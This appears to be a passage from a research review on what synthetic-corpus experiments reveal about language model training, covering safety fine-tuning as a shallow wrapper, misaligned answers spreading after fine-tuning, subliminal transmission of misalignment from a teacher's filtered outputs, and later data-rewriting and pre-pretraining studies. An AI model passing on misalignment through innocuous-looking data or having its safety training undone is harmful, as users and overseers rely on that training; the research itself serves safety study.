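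In one study, researchers trained a small model on strings from a grammar and taught it several tasks, including counting letters. In one version, 99.9 percent of the counting prompts were about the letter *a* and the rest were about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count only *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*. A model can answer all of these prompts correctly by counting *a* and adding one, but that method gives wrong answers on strings without this pattern, as the fine-tuned model did.

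Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing skill a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, they could restore much of the model's ability to count *a* by removing just 5 to 15 neurons. They could also still use a probe to recover the number of *a*s from the activations. Retraining the model to count *a* took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had originally learned to count *b*. The difference was larger when *b* had been common in pretraining, where retraining took 100 to 1,000 steps. A higher learning rate altered the original skill more, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper.

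They found something similar with TinyStories. They trained models to write stories with requested features, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. With the most effective method, only 12 percent of the stories still had a twist, the same as for a model that had never trained on stories with twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56 percent for the model originally trained on them and 31 percent for the other. After 300 steps it was 69 and 44 percent, and by 3,000 steps the difference had disappeared. Nearly all of the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, but the losses during retraining show the same pattern.

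In a later study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) modeled prompts whose safety depends on the combination of verb and object. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are fine. In their synthetic prompts, task tokens stand for verbs and strings from a grammar stand for objects. They divided the grammar's hidden symbols into two groups. Most task tokens make a safe prompt with the first group, and most make an unsafe one with the second. The small model first learned to carry out every task, and safety fine-tuning then taught it to answer unsafe prompts with a single "null" token, the toy equivalent of a refusal.

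Jain and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning changed the weights of the feed-forward layers only slightly. These small changes cancel much of the signal from unsafe prompts but affect safe ones much less, so safe and unsafe prompts form separate clusters in the activations. The researchers found similar clusters in Meta's Llama models. Their design is closer to real safety training than a design with two arbitrary answers, because the model has to recognize a category of prompts, although the researchers still define that category.

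### More unwanted examples in pretraining

If fine-tuning mostly selects among existing skills, the amount of unwanted behavior in pretraining should affect the results of later fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues trained four World 2 models with different shares of misaligned answers in pretraining, gave them all the same alignment stage, and then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers in one cell. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned answers in the other cells, both on its own and as a share of the percentage in the trained cell.

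| Task used for fine-tuning | 32.5% misaligned in pretraining | 100% misaligned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15 to 18% (ratio 0.27 to 0.31) | 15 to 18% (ratio 0.27 to 0.31) |
| Hardest | about 7% (ratio 0.20) | about 15% (ratio 0.37) |

For the easiest task, both figures stayed within these ranges at every share, but for the hardest, the spread roughly doubled. These are raw percentages, so a model still giving some misaligned answers after the alignment stage would score higher even without any spread. That probably doesn't explain the increase, because the easy-task experiments used the same pretraining conditions and showed no comparable rise. The researchers suggest that for a hard task, a model needs many misaligned answers in its pretraining data before it can give them across domains.

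This might seem to be a good reason to filter unwanted text out of pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some of it can be useful. A network with more features to represent than dimensions has to let their directions overlap, so adjusting one feature also disturbs others. They measure this *entanglement* for feature *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*,

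where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature is perpendicular to all others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another.

The toy corpus comes from three random processes that share four symbols, which gives 12 features for a network with four dimensions. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be below √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)), or 0.43 here. When one process supplied very little of the data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell toward the others' level of around 0.8. Nothing in this corpus is toxic, so the experiment supports only a general claim about rare features.

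Li and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The model with 10 percent 4chan data scored 49.5 out of 100 on one toxicity test, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text. They then shifted the models' activations away from the direction for toxicity. A weak shift lowered the score to 16.3 for the model with 4chan data but only to 36.3 for the clean one, with almost the same loss on ordinary text. Strong shifts lowered both scores further, but raised the loss more for the model with 4chan data. The benefit of adding 4chan data was greatest at 10 percent and shrank beyond that.

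The two studies don't contradict each other. In Askin and colleagues' experiment, more unwanted examples in pretraining made it easier to bring the behavior back, and in Li and colleagues', they made it easier to suppress. Both would follow if the model represents a behavior more clearly after seeing more of it. A developer would then have to weigh easier control against the risk that someone else fine-tunes the model. (*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds text about well-behaved AI systems.)

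### Learning a trait from unrelated data

A model can also acquire a disposition from data that doesn't seem to contain it. In *subliminal learning*, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model and picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the outputs are unrelated to that trait. For example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and also demonstrated it in a tiny image classifier.

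*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats this demonstration 100 times. The network has 13 outputs. The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits with ten of them, and the other three have no assigned meaning. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs, using only images of random noise. It then recognizes real digits with 55 percent accuracy on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

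Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain this with a simplified case in which teacher and student each take one training step. Let *g* be the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its ten digit outputs, so that moving the outputs along −*g* lowers the loss. The student's step on a noise image changes its own digit outputs by approximately

Δ*z* = −*c* *M* *M*ᵀ *g*,

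where *c* is a positive constant. The matrix *M* measures how strongly the meaningless outputs on the noise image and the digit outputs on a real image depend on the same weights. The part of this change that lies along −*g* is proportional to *c*‖*M*ᵀ*g*‖², which can't be negative. To a first approximation, the student therefore either gets better at digits or stays the same.

The same *M* appears twice because teacher and student start from the same weights. With different starting weights, the two matrices would differ, and their product could push the student toward the teacher or away from it. The number of meaningless outputs limits the rank of *M*, so with three such outputs, a single noise image can change the digit outputs in at most three independent directions.

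Because real training takes many steps, the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates still pointed slightly toward better digit recognition on 78 percent of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed this component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, but the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This is convincing evidence that the component caused the student to learn digit recognition, at least in this network.

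Subliminal learning may have a different cause in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect in those models as the student learning a fixed shift in its activations, but finds that this explanation doesn't work for the digit classifier. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the language-model effect to a particular fine-tuning method. The classifier also inherits a skill rather than a behavioral tendency.

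Askin and colleagues studied subliminal learning only in their natural-language grid. They trained students on a misaligned teacher's answers to harmless prompts, after filtering out any misaligned answers. On a set of medical and sports tests, Llama-3.1-8B students gave misaligned answers 57.6 percent of the time when the training prompts were broad and everyday, 25.6 percent when they were mathematics problems, and 6.7 percent without any such training. In related experiments, the prompts stayed fixed while different models wrote the answers. The teacher that supervised the student largely determined the tasks on which the student became misaligned, whichever model had written the answers. Experiments in the toy worlds could test whether this also holds when teacher and student share no web training.

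### A label is not a value

One can object that the toy model never became misaligned, because giving the first step of a walk is no worse than giving the last. Askin and colleagues accept that their corpus doesn't represent the content of harmful answers. They use it only to study generalization, or how a change in one cell affects the others. This is a good defense of the pretraining experiments, which would be far too expensive to repeat with large models. It's less convincing if the content of harmful text is part of why misalignment spreads.

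There is some evidence that misalignment after harmful fine-tuning draws on characters learned in pretraining. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an account in which models learn to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects a helpful assistant from among them. Harmful fine-tuning would then bring out a different character, along with its other bad habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified features in four models that, when strengthened, could produce misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

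*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in their activations. Models trained on the toy corpus show a similar pattern, even though the corpus contains no villains. In World 1, adding a single direction to the aligned model's activations reduced its aligned answers from 96 to 23 percent. Subtracting that direction from the misaligned model's activations raised its aligned answers only from 55 to 64 percent. A shared direction is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a persona.

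The alignment stage may connect the tasks in the toy model. In pretraining, the generator picks one of the two answers independently for each example, so nothing links the misaligned answers across tasks. The alignment stage then trains the model away from all the misaligned answers at once. Fine-tuning on one cell may partly undo that stage, which would also explain how the model could switch to the first step in one task after learning to give the last step in another. Researchers could test this by leaving some tasks out of the alignment stage and checking whether fine-tuning still changes the model's answers on them. They could also add named agents to the pretraining corpus, some of whom give the misaligned answer in every task, and measure how much further misalignment spreads when the model has a character to imitate.

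## How generated corpora differ from web-scale training data

A generated corpus leaves out most of what is in web text, and each omission casts doubt on different results. The table compares Allen-Zhu and Li's basic biography corpus, which has one fixed text per person, with the data described in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models. Olmo 3 is one of the few model families with published training data.

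| | Biographies | Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 3.9 billion | 5.5 trillion |
| Different documents | 100,000 | about 3.9 billion |
| Passes through the corpus | about 540 | about 1 |
| Average document | 73 tokens | about 930 tokens |
| Kinds of text | short biographies | web pages (76%), academic documents (14%), code (7%), mathematics and reference works (3%) |
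| Parameters per document | 1,240 | about 8 |

(The average length for Olmo 3 is for the larger pool from which the developers drew the final mix.)

### Hundreds of passes against one

Models usually train on web text in a single pass. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, reports that OLMo 2 was trained for 1 to 1.5 passes. But one pass through the training mix can include several copies of the same page. For the next generation, Olmo 3, the developers repeated mathematical web pages about four and a half times, and they avoid repeating any kind of text more than about four to seven times.

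Extra passes over the same text stop helping long before the 540th. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the gains continue to about 16 passes and end at 40. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how many new tokens would have improved a model as much as the repeated ones did. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of the same amount of new text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four to five passes in short training runs and about ten in long ones.

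These figures are about predicting new text, whereas the biography experiments measure memorized facts. For memorization, how often the model sees a fact matters more than how many passes it makes over the corpus, and a fact can appear on many pages in a single pass. According to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, OLMo 2's corpus mentions Luxembourg 6.8 million times and China 441 million times.

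The larger difference is in how facts are worded. Olmo 3's developers removed exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the web documents at that stage, and then near copies. The remaining texts that state a well-known fact will therefore mostly word it differently. This makes the failure of models trained on one fixed biography per person a poor guide to how models learn about famous people, though it may still apply to facts that appear in only one text on the web.

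### Even frequencies and independent attributes

In the basic biography corpus, every person appears equally often. On the web, even among countries, China appears 65 times as often as Luxembourg, and most subjects are far rarer than either. *LMEnt* places 99.7 percent of the subjects in Wikipedia outside the most frequently mentioned group.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The models correctly answered 26 to 33 percent of questions about facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions and 79 to 89 percent of those about more common facts. These counts are rough because any sentence containing both names in a fact counted as a mention. In a larger web-trained model, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025)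 found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of correct recall. Accuracy measured on a generated corpus where all facts are equally common therefore can't predict a web-trained model's accuracy without information about how common the tested facts are.

Uneven frequencies also create shortcuts. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the correlation with area is 0.62 on a logarithmic scale), so a model can often guess the larger of two countries by choosing the one mentioned more often. In the biographies, by contrast, how often a person appears is unrelated to where they were born. When *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* made the countries about equally common, the shortcut weakened and the model learned the correct method sooner. An even corpus can therefore make models look better at finding the right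 method than they would be on web text.

Allen-Zhu and Li's generator also draws five of the six attributes independently. Real attributes are often related, and *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025) found strong correlations between city, country and continent in language models' predictions. To study the effect of correlated attributes, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added correlations between surnames and attributes to the biographies. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the generator picked a value at random.

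They then tried to detect made-up answers from the model's confidence and from probes on its activations. Some methods worked well when attributes were independent (ρ = 0) but much worse at ρ = 0.9. A model that has learned the pattern can be just as confident about a stranger's birthplace as about a fact it has memorized. Training models to answer "I don't know" about strangers also worked less well, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. Zucchet and colleagues' finding that low confidence reveals some wrong answers about strangers may therefore depend partly on their data having independent attributes.

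Independence also affects the estimate of two bits per parameter. With 200 possible birth cities, a birthplace contains 7.6 bits if it is independent of the surname, but only about 1.2 bits if the surname predicts it with ρ = 0.9. A model that uses the correlation could store several times as many birthplaces in the same space. But *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity* (2025) found that ignoring correlations can lead researchers to overestimate the capacity of Hopfield networks, a simple kind of artificial memory. Nobody has shown that the same is true of language models, so it isn't clear whether capacity estimates based on independent biographies are too high or too low.

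### One format, few words and short documents

The biographies always cover the same six attributes, with about 50 templates for each. Olmo 3 sorts its web pages into 24 topics, and the same fact may appear in a news story, a table or a forum argument. Experiments on the toy corpus can show that varying the wording or order helps, but not how much of that variety the web already provides.

The vocabulary is often smaller too. Eldan and Li based TinyStories on about 1,500 basic words, and their models keep only the 10,000 most common tokens. SmolLM3, an open web-trained model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The difference matters most for claims about how large a model must be to write well, because a model needs far less capacity for 1,500 words than for the language of law, chemistry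 and computer code.

In a 73-token biography, every fact is within a few sentences of the person's name. The average web page in Olmo 3's pool has about 840 tokens and the average academic document about 9,600, so a fact may be thousands of tokens away from the name. The text in between may also call the person "the director" or "her brother". Experiments on short biographies therefore probably understate how hard it is to connect a fact to a name in long documents.

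### Room for facts, and competition for it

The biography model has 1,240 parameters for each person, while the larger Olmo 3 model has about eight for each document. At two bits per parameter, the Olmo model can store about 17 bits per document, roughly enough for one birth date. Allen-Zhu and Li could rule out lack of capacity as the reason their model failed to answer questions, but a web-trained model may be missing a fact because it lacked the capacity to store it.

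Facts also compete with everything else in the corpus for the model's capacity. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) bounds the capacity for random facts above by the total capacity minus what the model uses for grammar and other regularities. A model trained only on biographies has very little else to learn. In Olmo 3's mix, by contrast, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 percent of the tokens.

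*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this competition by mixing biographies of 320,000 invented people with web text. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about these people when biographies made up 25 percent of the mixture or less. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30 percent. Longer training barely helped. With 20 percent biographies and 512 billion training tokens, accuracy was still close to zero, even though each person had appeared about 3,000 times.

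Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which the model uses its limited capacity for whatever lowers its average loss most. Storing a fact lowers the loss each time the fact appears, so the benefit depends on how often it appears per token of training text, not on the total number of exposures. Each person comes up about once every 7 million tokens in Allen-Zhu and Li's corpus, but came up only about once every 170 million in the long mixed run. At the lower frequency, the small model could lower its average loss more by using its capacity for general English.

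A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so using more capacity on that text helps less, and the biographies become worth storing. As this explanation predicts, models memorized more people when Gu and colleagues randomly removed some biographies, which made the remaining ones more frequent. The results are evidence against using the 100 or 1,000 exposures from a pure biography corpus as a rule for web training.

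Some developers now avoid web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) describes general-purpose models trained entirely on text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and claims high factual accuracy with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than other models of similar size. Fully generated corpora are no longer limited to toy experiments, although this one covers much more than a toy corpus built from a table of invented people.

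### What models learn before and after the facts

A model trained from scratch on biographies has to learn what a name is and how a sentence works while learning where people were born. Olmo 3, by contrast, is trained on most of its question-and-answer data in a later stage of 100 billion tokens, after it has learned English from nearly 6 trillion tokens of ordinary text.

This matters most for findings about timing. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention weights of a trained one, it began learning facts without the usual long plateau. A web-trained model presumably already has suitable attention weights, so it might also learn facts about new people without such a plateau. The length of a toy model's plateau therefore can't be used to estimate how long a web-trained model needs to learn new facts.

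Most toy models also skip *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The biography model gets some fine-tuning on questions, but only so that it can answer them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for the Olmo 3 family. That is less than 1 percent of their total training text, but the token count understates the importance of post-training, which took about 9 of the 56 days spent on the first 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The developers later continued one part of post-training for another 21 days.

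Post-training can change whether a model admits ignorance, writes out its reasoning or refuses a request, so a toy model's rate of invented answers or unwanted behavior is a poor estimate of an assistant's. This is less of a problem for findings about what a model stores during pretraining.

### Two ways to be misled

A toy experiment can show an effect that exists only because the corpus is clean or uniform. In a pure biography corpus, the amount a model can store grows in proportion to its size, so a model half as large should learn about half as much. In Gu and colleagues' mixed corpora, small models learned almost nothing, and accuracy rose quickly above 60 percent once a model was large enough. A small model chosen for a mixed corpus using the proportional rule could therefore learn hardly any of the biographies.

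The opposite error is to conclude that an effect doesn't exist when the model was just too small to show it. Trained on web text alone, the 163-million-parameter model in the country-comparison study never learned to compare countries and ended up choosing one by its position in the question. The researchers found the correct method in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on web text, so the small model's failure doesn't show that ordinary text can't teach the comparison. Krestnikov could also have missed his models' preference for correct solutions over random errors, since it appeared only in the largest of his original models.

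Fixing one error can introduce the other. Adding generated examples to the training text helped the small model learn the comparison, but when the researchers added too many, the model skipped the stage of relying on position, which was part of what they wanted to study. They could see this effect only because they had tried several amounts.

### Which claims can carry over

One example is enough to show that something is possible. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on generated biographies and found that a model can recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it, so accurate recitation doesn't guarantee usable knowledge. Their experiments don't show how common this problem is in models trained on web data.

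A claim about the direction of an effect, such as that rewording a fact makes it easier to use, can also carry over, but only if it states what stays fixed. Chai and Xiong found that larger models tolerate fewer passes when the amount of distinct text is fixed. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the amount of distinct text grew with the model, the best number hardly changed. When total training tokens per parameter were fixed instead, larger models lost less from repetition. The claim that larger models cope worse with repetition is therefore true only in the first of these cases.

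Mechanisms are often the most useful findings, because researchers can look for them in a larger model without assuming that the toy numbers apply. The knapsack explanation predicts that models will learn more useful patterns instead of rare facts, and that the cutoff will shift as models grow. This can hold even if the 30 percent threshold for a 70-million-parameter model does not apply to Olmo 3. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* likewise relies on the same general patterns appearing in its toy worlds and in natural language.

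Sizes, thresholds and rates measured on generated corpora shouldn't be applied to web-scale data without new measurements. The jump from 9.7 to 96.6 percent correct answers depends on how many versions of each biography there are and what else is in the corpus. Thresholds can vary widely even within one study. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments, the most harmful number of repeats was about nine times lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

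A formula tested at several sizes is safer than a single number, but only within the range tested. Chai and Xiong's measure of the cost of repetition is

*z* = (*R* − 1) × *N* / *U*,

where *R* is the number of passes, *N* the number of parameters and *U* the number of different tokens. The extra loss from repetition grew roughly in proportion to *z* across models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. In those experiments, *z* was never much above 100, while for Allen-Zhu and Li's basic biography corpus it is about 9,000. Even a well-tested formula for web text therefore can't be assumed to hold for the toy corpus, and a formula fitted to the biographies would be just as uncertain for the web.

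## Toy findings tested in ordinary text

Some toy findings have counterparts in experiments where a model trains mainly on web pages. Researchers add generated text, rewrite some of the pages, or try a network design that did well on toy tasks. The results are harder to interpret because the researchers no longer have a complete record of the training text, but they can still compare models that differ in only one or two ways.

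### Rewritten web pages

Rewording made a very large difference in the biography experiments, and developers can easily apply it by having a language model rewrite web pages and adding the new versions to the training text. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu calls this practice an application of the biography result. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI team, 2025) instead describes the biography work as a toy study that ran alongside the first experiments with rewritten web pages.

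DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, developed BeyondWeb, a method for rewriting web pages, for example as questions and answers or in a teacher's tone. The company trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The average score on 14 benchmarks was 63.7 percent with BeyondWeb, 61.1 percent with a competing set of rewritten pages, and 56.6 percent with RedPajama, an ordinary web collection.

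The 7.1-point gain over RedPajama probably overstates the effect of rewriting. DatologyAI rewrote pages from a selected, high-quality part of a different web collection, while RedPajama has had very little filtering. Better pages might have raised the score without any rewriting.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, made a fairer comparison by taking the original and rewritten pages from the same source. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Half of the text was original pages from a high-quality part of FineWeb, another web collection, and the other half was pages from the same part, rewritten by a language model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows the average benchmark score for some of the prompts.

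| Second half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| More original pages | 11.82 |
| Facts in textbook style | 11.81 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Table with a question | 14.83 |
| Mathematical word problem with solution | 15.31 |

Eleven of the 12 prompts used by Niklaus and colleagues improved the score compared with original pages from the same source. They conclude that most ways of rewriting add little to well-chosen web text because they compare these scores with 13.77, the result for DCLM, the best web collection they tried. None of the rewritten pages in the table came from DCLM.

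The format mattered more than the rewording itself. Rewriting a page in Wikipedia style added 1.3 points, while turning it into a mathematical problem added 3.5. The biography experiments varied only the wording and order of sentences, so they couldn't have shown this. But some of the benchmarks consist of mathematical word problems or questions about tables, so part of the gain may come from practice with the test format. The rewriting model might also have added knowledge, but that doesn't seem to explain much, because a rewriting model 27 times as large gave a slightly lower score (14.76).

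For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured their loss on held-out text. With one third rewritten pages and two thirds original ones, models reached a given loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. The best share of rewritten pages varied with the size of the model and the amount of data, but settled near 30 percent. (The original pages were unfiltered, so the rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning them up.)

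Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on web pages alone. Training only on textbook-style text, which a language model wrote from a few keywords, was considerably worse and gave a higher loss on many kinds of text. A mix with one-third textbook-style text became better than pure web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and a mix with two-thirds remained worse.

This seems to conflict with the biography experiments, in which every text in the best corpus was a rewording. But that corpus contained each fact in five wordings. A corpus of only rewritten pages may contain most rare facts in just one wording, and it lacks anything the rewriting model left out. A mixture of original and rewritten pages is closer to the biography experiments if some pages appear in both forms.

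Even a reliable benchmark gain is weaker evidence than the biography result. The biography experiment changed only the text around the facts and kept the facts, questions and number of exposures the same. Rewriting a web page can change its length, format, spelling and facts at once. A benchmark average also combines factual questions with reading comprehension, arithmetic and common sense, so it can rise even if the model recalls no more facts from the rewritten pages.

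These three studies measure averages, so they show that rewriting can be useful, but not that it works by linking facts to names, as it does in the biographies. A closer test would track individual facts. Researchers could choose several thousand facts that each appear on only one page, have a language model rewrite the pages for a random half, and then test the trained model on all the facts.

### A few thousand sentences of grammar

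Grammar is easier to test this way, because a researcher can generate sentences that follow one particular rule. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) investigated why models that write fluently still fail some grammar tests. They used BLiMP, a set of 67 tests made of sentence pairs. In each pair, a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than a very similar ungrammatical one. GPT-2 small, trained on 100 million tokens of web text, scored worse than guessing (below 50 percent) on nine of these tests.

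For each of the nine tests, the researchers replaced 1 percent of the web text with documents written by a language model. These were ordinary documents in various genres, but each contained a sentence with the grammatical pattern being tested. The 1 million replacement tokens included only about 3,000 such sentences. As a control, the researchers trained a model with 1 percent generated text that didn't target any grammatical rule. The table shows four of the tests, with made-up example sentences.

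| Correct | Incorrect | Web text only | Untargeted text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only guests who Mara likes ever stay. | Guests who only Mara likes ever stay. | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| It's herself who Mara blamed. | It's herself who blamed Mara. | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Has Mara ever sung? | Mara has ever sung. | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| The boys who met Mara hurt themselves. | The boys who met Mara hurt herself. | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

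Targeted sentences helped on eight of the nine tests, though the model still did worse than guessing on two of those eight. They did not help on the test in the last row, perhaps because "Mara" is so close to the verb that the model treats it as the subject.

Far fewer targeted sentences sometimes worked almost as well. With 30 in the whole corpus, the score in the second row was 72.3 percent. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scores 49.6 percent on this test.

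The knapsack explanation can account for both this result and the seemingly conflicting one from Gu and colleagues' mixed corpora, where even a fairly large share of biographies taught small models almost nothing. A grammatical rule takes up far less capacity than the details of 320,000 people. It also came up more often, about once every 3.3 million tokens even at the smallest dose, compared with once every 170 million for each person in the longest mixed run.

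The scores seem noisy. In the first row, the model scored 41.9 percent with 0.01 percent targeted text, 31.0 percent with 0.1 percent and 69.4 percent with 1 percent, with no obvious reason for the dip. The targeted sentences also follow the same templates as the test, so a model could score higher by learning the template without learning the general rule. Renduchintala and Bhatia report that training on one pattern often improved the scores on related ones, which suggests that the model learned more than the template.

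### Abstract sequences before language

In *synthetic pre-pretraining*, a model first trains briefly on program-generated sequences that contain no language, then on ordinary text. One common kind of sequence consists of many types of brackets, where each opening bracket must eventually have a matching closing one. Another comes from a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Earlier studies found that models learned language faster after this initial training. Two papers from 2026 differ in their conclusions about the method.

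Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, first repeated an earlier experiment that used automaton data as a warm-up before training on ordinary text. The warm-up lowered the perplexity of a 400-million-parameter model, trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text, by 5.4 percent. They then changed the scale of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0 percent, and the warm-up no longer made any difference.

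They also varied whether the warm-up was added to the training on ordinary text or replaced some of it. When it was added to a fixed amount of ordinary text, it helped a 336-million-parameter model trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens. With 1 billion tokens and the best starting weights, the benefit disappeared. When they kept the total computation fixed, so that the warm-up took 1 to 10 percent of it away from ordinary text, no kind of warm-up produced a significantly lower loss. Even a model with only 100 million tokens of text did better by training on them again than by training on brackets.

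*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) compared three model sizes and four mixtures of ordinary text. In 9 of the 12 combinations, training on brackets first raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points. Models with 3 billion parameters were still 1.2 to 1.6 points ahead after 100 billion tokens. With 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

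| | Stern and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 881 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Most ordinary text | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Computation for the warm-up | mostly taken from ordinary training | added to ordinary training |
| Control with ordinary text | one continuous run | restart after the warm-up |
| Scale of starting weights | varied | fixed |
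| Main measure | loss on unseen web text | ten benchmarks |

The extra computation alone doesn't explain the second result. The warm-up adds about 5 percent more computation to the standard runs and 1 percent to the longest. Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained control models for the same number of extra steps on ordinary text, and the models warmed up on brackets did better in 10 of the 12 combinations, by about one point on average. In one long run, the model with the warm-up scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the model without it did after 84 billion, a difference far larger than the amount of training the warm-up added.

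One weakness of the control is that it restarts the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and the learning-rate schedule after the first 500 steps. A restart makes sense when the data switches from brackets to language, but not when both phases use ordinary text. Stern and colleagues found that resetting the optimizer made their own control worse, so they ran it as one continuous phase. The larger study also never varied the scale of the starting weights, although changing that scale removed the benefit in Stern and colleagues' reproduction.

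Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, because the larger study also found gains at 500 million and 1 billion parameters, while the 881-million-parameter model showed none in loss or benchmarks. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter runs with better starting weights and a continuous control would probably do the most to settle the question.

If the benefit is real, it may not come from grammar, which was the original explanation. The bracket warm-up made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text in all 12 combinations, but only one combination showed a steady gain on BLiMP. Warming up on removing duplicate symbols instead lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this task only requires a model to detect that a symbol has appeared, while the useful tasks require it to find where.

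But models don't retain everything from the warm-up. Stern and colleagues found that models' predictions on the warm-up data started to get worse as soon as ordinary training began. Filling 5 percent of every training batch with warm-up data prevented this, but didn't clearly make the models better at language.

### A network design from toy tasks

For network designs, the toy experiments came first and the large ones followed. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained small models on five kinds of generated data, including invented biographies, arithmetic without written steps, and lists of links that the model had to follow from one item to the next. Models did better with *Canon layers*, which give each position in the text direct access to the three before it:

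*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀*h*ₜ + *w*₁*h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃*h*ₜ₋₃

Here *h*ₜ is the list of numbers that the network holds for token *t*, and each *w* is a list of learned weights that multiply those numbers one by one. A standard transformer has to use attention to move information between tokens, even from just the previous word. With Canon layers, small transformers could follow chains of links at least twice as long as without them.

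Allen-Zhu then tested the same designs on real text, training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a typical size for university research. Most of the differences between them disappeared. At this size, a different random initialization or data order can change a benchmark score by 2 to 4 points, enough to hide a modest improvement.

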